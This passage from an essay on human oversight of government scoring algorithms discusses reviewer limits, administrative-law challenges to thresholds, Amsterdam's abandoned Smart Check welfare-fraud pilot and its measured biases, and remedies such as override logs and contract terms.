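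But even a careful reviewer would find discrimination hard to detect, because it is usually a pattern across many cases and she sees one at a time. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 40% of women and 30% of men who are equally qualified. In a batch of ten women and ten men, it would recommend rejecting four women and three men on average. But in about 40% of such batches, it would recommend rejecting no more women than men, so the reviewer would have no reason to suspect discrimination. An analyst with 1,000 recommendations for each sex would see about 400 rejections for women and 300 for men, a gap far too large to be chance.

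A statistical audit is much better at finding discrimination than a person who reviews individual files. The reviewer may still notice an obvious case, such as a model that lowers someone's score for having a foreign surname, if the screen shows that the surname affected the score.

### The case for a named person

The best argument for human oversight is that a person can listen and be held to account, which has little to do with catching errors in predictions. If a claimant explains that her employer entered the wrong dates, a caseworker can call the employer, while a model can use only information its designers provided fields for. A court or a supervisor can also question a named official about her reasons. Green reasonably worries that the official becomes a scapegoat, but the claimant would be worse off if nobody had to answer for the decision.

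This argument supports review at the request of the person affected, the main kind the British Act provides. The reviewer then sees cases where someone has a complaint and possibly new facts, rather than a long run of mostly fine files. That should reduce the boredom Bainbridge worried about.

A right to ask for human review is weak because most people don't ask. In Michigan, the agency eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Green sees the same weakness in the right to human intervention generally, because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know they have the right.

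Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency would make 1,000 wrong decisions without human review. If staff check every case beforehand and catch 20% of the errors, they prevent 200. If the agency instead reviews cases only on request, and 10% of the people affected ask and 80% of their cases are corrected, it corrects 80 errors. 25% would have to ask for the second approach to match the first. Using both would prevent or correct 264 errors, because 10% of the 800 people missed by the first check would still ask, and the reviewer would correct 64 of their 80 cases.

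The speed of a review also matters, because correcting a decision after three months may do little for someone who lost her flat after two. A right to review protects people much better if their payments continue until the review is over.

### Conditions for a review that counts

A reviewer can correct a wrong output only if she has the information to recognise it, the time to look and the authority to change it. If these conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has access to the fact that reveals the error in 80% of wrong suspensions, has time to find it in 50% and feels able to act on it in 90%. She will then correct 36% of them (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). Giving her enough time in every case would double that to 72%, while removing all fear of her supervisor would raise it only to 40%. If any one of the three conditions is never met, she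 will correct none of the errors, even if the other two always are.

The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims lacked information, the Polish counsellors lacked time, and many of Michigan's examiners lacked authority. If a law requires "meaningful" review without specifying the information, time and authority reviewers must have, each agency is left to find out which of these its reviewers lack, and it can ignore the problem.

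Independent information about the case is more useful than more information about the model. Allegheny's screeners caught errors without knowing which facts had raised a score, probably because they had heard the caller. An official who gets only a detailed explanation of the score can check whether the explanation makes sense, but she may not be able to tell whether it is true.

Feedback works more slowly, but a caseworker who never learns what happened to the people she suspended can't improve, and her managers can't tell whether she is catching errors. Spatola's own research suggests that the problem may grow with time. People who were used to a system that simply gave them answers became worse at noticing when it was wrong, even when the error was obvious. He recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time, and monitor how much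 they rely on it.

An agency can measure how well its staff catch errors by slipping test files with known errors into their ordinary workload, much as airports show fake weapons to the staff who watch X-ray screens. If a team catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The test should also include correct recommendations, since a team that rejected everything would score 100% on the errors. The files have to be invented or long closed, so that nobody loses money over a test. Staff may learn to recognise the test files, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so staff probably catch a smaller share of real errors than the test suggests. A court would still learn more from the result than from a statement that a human makes the final decision.

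A law could also set a schedule for the review. Suppose a benefits office lets software decide requests for small emergency grants. The law could require an official to approve each of the first 200 decisions before it takes effect, review each of the next 800 within a week, and then check a random tenth of the rest.

Such a schedule specifies who reviews, how many cases and when, which most oversight laws do not. Even if the official finds no serious errors in the first 200 decisions, though, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. After 1,000 decisions without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.3%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for small grants if the office can quickly correct a wrong refusal. An agency that uses software to stop people's main benefit would need a longer first stage, and a rule for going back to it when reviewers start finding mistakes.

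## Who should decide how staff and system are tied together?

Often the software supplier, or an agency manager who keeps the supplier's settings, chooses how many decisions an official checks, which score stops a payment and who must approve an override. Mulligan and Bamberger think these are policy choices, so agencies should make them themselves, openly and with reasons. Critics reply that this would be slow and would hold software to a standard that human officials have never met. Amsterdam took unusual care over a welfare tool, and its experience partly supports both sides.

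### Buying a policy

Mulligan and Bamberger start with purchasing because agencies usually buy thresholds, prediction targets and override rules along with the software. American purchasing law has goals such as a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that makes a rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments and explain its final choice. But the Act exempts rules about contracts, internal management, loans, grants and benefits. Some departments voluntarily gave up part of the exemption around 1971. The Department of Agriculture took it back in 2013, and the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025. The federal tax service has described its predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback.

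Agencies may also know too little about what they buy to explain it. When Brauneis and Goodman made the records requests described earlier, for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm. Only one of 16 courts gave any information about a risk assessment tool, and most claimed an exemption. The courts' replies may reflect secrecy more than ignorance. Most agencies, however, had no record of what their model was for, which is better evidence of ignorance because an agency that had debated the question would probably have written something down.

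The argument next relies on older court cases about numbers. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the Parole Board had issued a table that gave a range of months in prison for each combination of six offence classes and four score bands. The table closely resembled the matrices that courts now use for bail. The Board called its guidelines general statements of policy, but the court held that they affected prisoners so substantially that the public should have had a chance to take part in writing them.

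In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and an internal memo set the height at eight feet. Judge Richard Posner rejected setting the height this way because the figure could not be derived from the word "appropriate". A threshold of 70 can't be derived from a benefits statute either. Another court sent back a decision about carbon monoxide monitors in mines because the agency had considered false negatives but not false positives.

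Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that an agency should justify on the record any setting that limits later discretion or reflects a value judgment that neither the statute nor the science settles. The agency would need technical advice and would have to make clear to the public that it was choosing between values. Software that guards a network or manages supplies would mostly be exempt.

Agencies have a way out because the cases depend on whether a policy binds officials, and an agency can say that its staff are free to override the software. Courts have sometimes looked past such statements to what officials actually do, which varies a lot. ICE officers almost never rejected advice to detain, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of it. So an agency may not know whether it has made a binding rule until it has used the tool for a year. The Act also covers only federal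 agencies, and many of the best-studied tools belong to states and counties, which have their own procedural laws.

### Citron and the programmer's rule

The law professor Danielle Citron had raised a related problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), when agencies were automating with rules that programmers wrote by hand. As Mulligan and Bamberger summarise it, she objected that programmers could distort policy when they translated it into code, partly because they preferred yes-or-no questions. She thought agencies should not automate decisions that call for judgment about circumstances. For other decisions, she wanted audit trails that recorded the facts and rules behind each one, training on automation bias, and hearing officers who explained in detail why they relied on a system.

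Machine learning changes the problem because nobody writes the rule, and a model can copy officials' decisions without their reasons. Officials can also change their minds when new research appears, whereas a model keeps its original goal until somebody changes it. Ryan Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that hands its judgment to a system it doesn't understand weakens its claim to that power.

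Citron's audit trail mainly helps a claimant who already has a decision to contest. Mulligan and Bamberger want the agency to justify the threshold before anyone loses a payment. An agency should probably do both, because a claimant can't fix a bad threshold by winning her appeal.

### Three objections

Making a federal rule often takes more than a year, and a supplier may update its model every few months, so an agency that needed public comment on every update would never catch up. But Mulligan and Bamberger don't insist on full rulemaking. An agency could consult once on the threshold and how far it may move, then again when changes since the last consultation would alter the result for, say, 5% of people. The Polish ministry's secret change to its categories would have far exceeded that limit. The limit has to be cumulative, because otherwise ten updates could each change the result for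 a different 1% of people without prompting a consultation.

The law professor Cary Coglianese raises a harder objection, that human judgment is opaque too. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that a digital tool should be compared with the human process it would replace, flaws included. Mulligan and Bamberger themselves quote a senior judge who told the sociologist Angèle Christin that a judge could decide the same case completely differently two weeks later, and who thought this was justice.

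One reply is that a bad threshold affects every file, while a biased caseworker affects only her own. That is a good reason to examine the threshold carefully, but it doesn't justify ignoring the caseworkers. An office with 200 slightly biased caseworkers can do as much harm as one with a biased model, and is less likely to discover it.

The third worry is that agencies will avoid useful tools, because the duty falls only on those that adopt something new. If the fall in children's injuries in the Colorado trial was real, two years of consultation would have delayed a tool that protected children. However, Colorado's score came without a threshold, default or recommendation, so it limited discretion very little and would need less justification under Mulligan and Bamberger's test. Tools that steer staff towards one answer would need the most.

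### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often. One document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

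The model used 15 facts, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. It also planned with some care how staff would work with the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, describes a process in which one official would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged. They had training and written instructions meant to prevent automation bias.

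Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved. Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that the tool was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later called the council's input valuable, which is true of its comments on the variables, but omitted its main message, that the city should stop.

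Officials also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model:

| First version of the model | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
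| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model seems to have been unfair to people without Dutch citizenship on the measure in the second row, and to Dutch citizens on the measure in the third. If the groups differ in how many applications need investigating, making one measure equal will generally make another unequal. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is sensible, but it is the kind that Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make in public. Members of the elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

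In a test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then retrained it so that past applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less if they had deserved investigation and for more if they had not. Most of the gap disappeared, but a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they had the opposite bias, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

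In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had but was hardly any better at picking the right ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

The training data offers a fairly simple explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample will tend to flag too many applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold from 0.56, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

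Some of that bias may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants overall, roughly the rate in the table. A 22% difference would then mean it wrongly flagged 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men, a gap of three percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The city would have needed around 4,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have provided enough applications at the pilot's pace.

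Accounts also differ on what the pilot compared. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier work, on different applicants.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a tool with "enormous bias". The project had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

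Coglianese's objection looks strong here. Stopping a tool that couldn't beat the caseworkers was reasonable, but nobody had to justify going back to them. Amsterdam's safeguards worked in one respect, since the city tested the tool on a limited scale and then gave it up. But they worked late, because the people who doubted whether the city should score applicants at all could only suggest changes to the model. Green's proposal would have forced that argument earlier by letting an elected body refuse permission before an agency uses a tool.

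Consulting people may not win their consent. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which even a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. It calls for involving vulnerable groups in development, but an agency that does so should expect some of them to reject the system.

### What would change for the caseworker

People have proposed quite different ways to improve the ties between staff and software, and some would hardly affect the caseworker with her score of 78.

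| Remedy | What would change in her day |
|---|---|
| Contestable design | She sees the threshold and can challenge the score on the screen |
| Jones's seven principles | Nothing directly, but they guide whoever designs her job |
| Published override rules | She knows in advance which reasons count and who must approve |
| Override logs | The system stores her decision beside the recommendation |
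| Trial of the whole procedure | For a few months, chance decides which version of the screen or form she gets |
| Algorithm register | Nothing, though claimants may ask her better questions |

Mulligan and Bamberger's own proposal is contestable design, in which the system shows staff the value judgments built into it and lets them question its results while they work, so that their objections can improve it. The caseworker could mark the late income reports as the office's fault and see whether the score of 78 changes, whereas an explanation would only show her that the late reports raised it.

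Such a system should also direct the caseworker's attention to cases it has not flagged. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research in which radiologists carefully checked scans that software had marked as cancer but rarely checked those it had marked as normal, so they caught almost none of the cancers the software had missed. In aviation research, handing an automated task back to people from time to time made them more attentive afterwards, so the caseworker might get every twentieth file without a score.

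Mulligan and Bamberger also want staff to be able to change thresholds easily. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument. If the public has helped choose a threshold of 70, a caseworker shouldn't be able to lower it to 60 on her own, and two caseworkers with different thresholds would treat the same claimant differently. It seems better to let caseworkers see and challenge the threshold but leave changes to the agency, which would have to explain them.

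Jones offers seven Fair Automation Practices Principles as a checklist for people who design or regulate the whole arrangement of staff and system. The principles are informed risk assessment, transparent processes, detection and correction of errors, attention to sensitive situations, tests for discrimination, comparison of different ways to divide work between people and machines, and an inventory of what is and isn't predictable. Amsterdam did most of this and still ended up with a tool it couldn't use. The principles are useful for raising questions, but they don't define how much error or bias is too much, or who decides.

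Publishing rules for when staff may override a score is a cheaper option. A caseworker who knows that a correct payslip is sufficient reason to reject a score no longer has to guess how her supervisor will react, and a claimant's lawyer can hold the agency to the rule. The list of accepted reasons needs an "other" category, or staff will pick a false reason, as Polish counsellors did for homeless clients.

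An override log helps only if it also records when staff accept the system's output and when they change the data. Otherwise it will miss workarounds like those in the Polish job centres. The log can also discourage staff from overriding the system, as the warning in the Polish software may have done. An agency could reduce this effect by giving supervisors only team totals and letting a separate group read individual entries to look for faults in the model.

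A trial of the whole procedure is the most demanding remedy and the only one that tests whether the others work. The office could keep the same model, randomly assign files to two versions of the override form, and compare how many wrong suspensions go uncorrected under each. Amsterdam tested its model on real applications but didn't compare different ways for staff to use it.

Registers help caseworkers less than any other remedy, and they can mislead everyone else. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. These claims predate the pilot, and the entry gives no pilot results. Registers would be much more useful if agencies had to post results in them.

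### Writing it into the contract

An agency can do little of this if its supplier controls the settings and the records. *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that agencies consider a supplier's openness as well as its price and require data sharing in the contract, though it acknowledges drawbacks. To log overrides and run trials, an agency would need a contract that at least lets it change the threshold, export each recommendation with the final decision, and learn of updates before they take effect.

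Two recent White House budget office memoranda set rules for federal purchasing, but neither is mainly about thresholds or overrides. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to protect competition, avoid dependence on one supplier and control how suppliers use government data. It could help an agency get hold of its own records. M-26-04, issued that December, requires contract terms on accuracy and ideological neutrality for language models.

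Small agencies would also need help negotiating such terms. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted central teams of experts, modelled on two federal technology units, 18F and the US Digital Service. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service.

Amsterdam avoided the problem by building Smart Check itself. When journalists asked for the model, the city gave them several versions of it, along with the code. It later ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.
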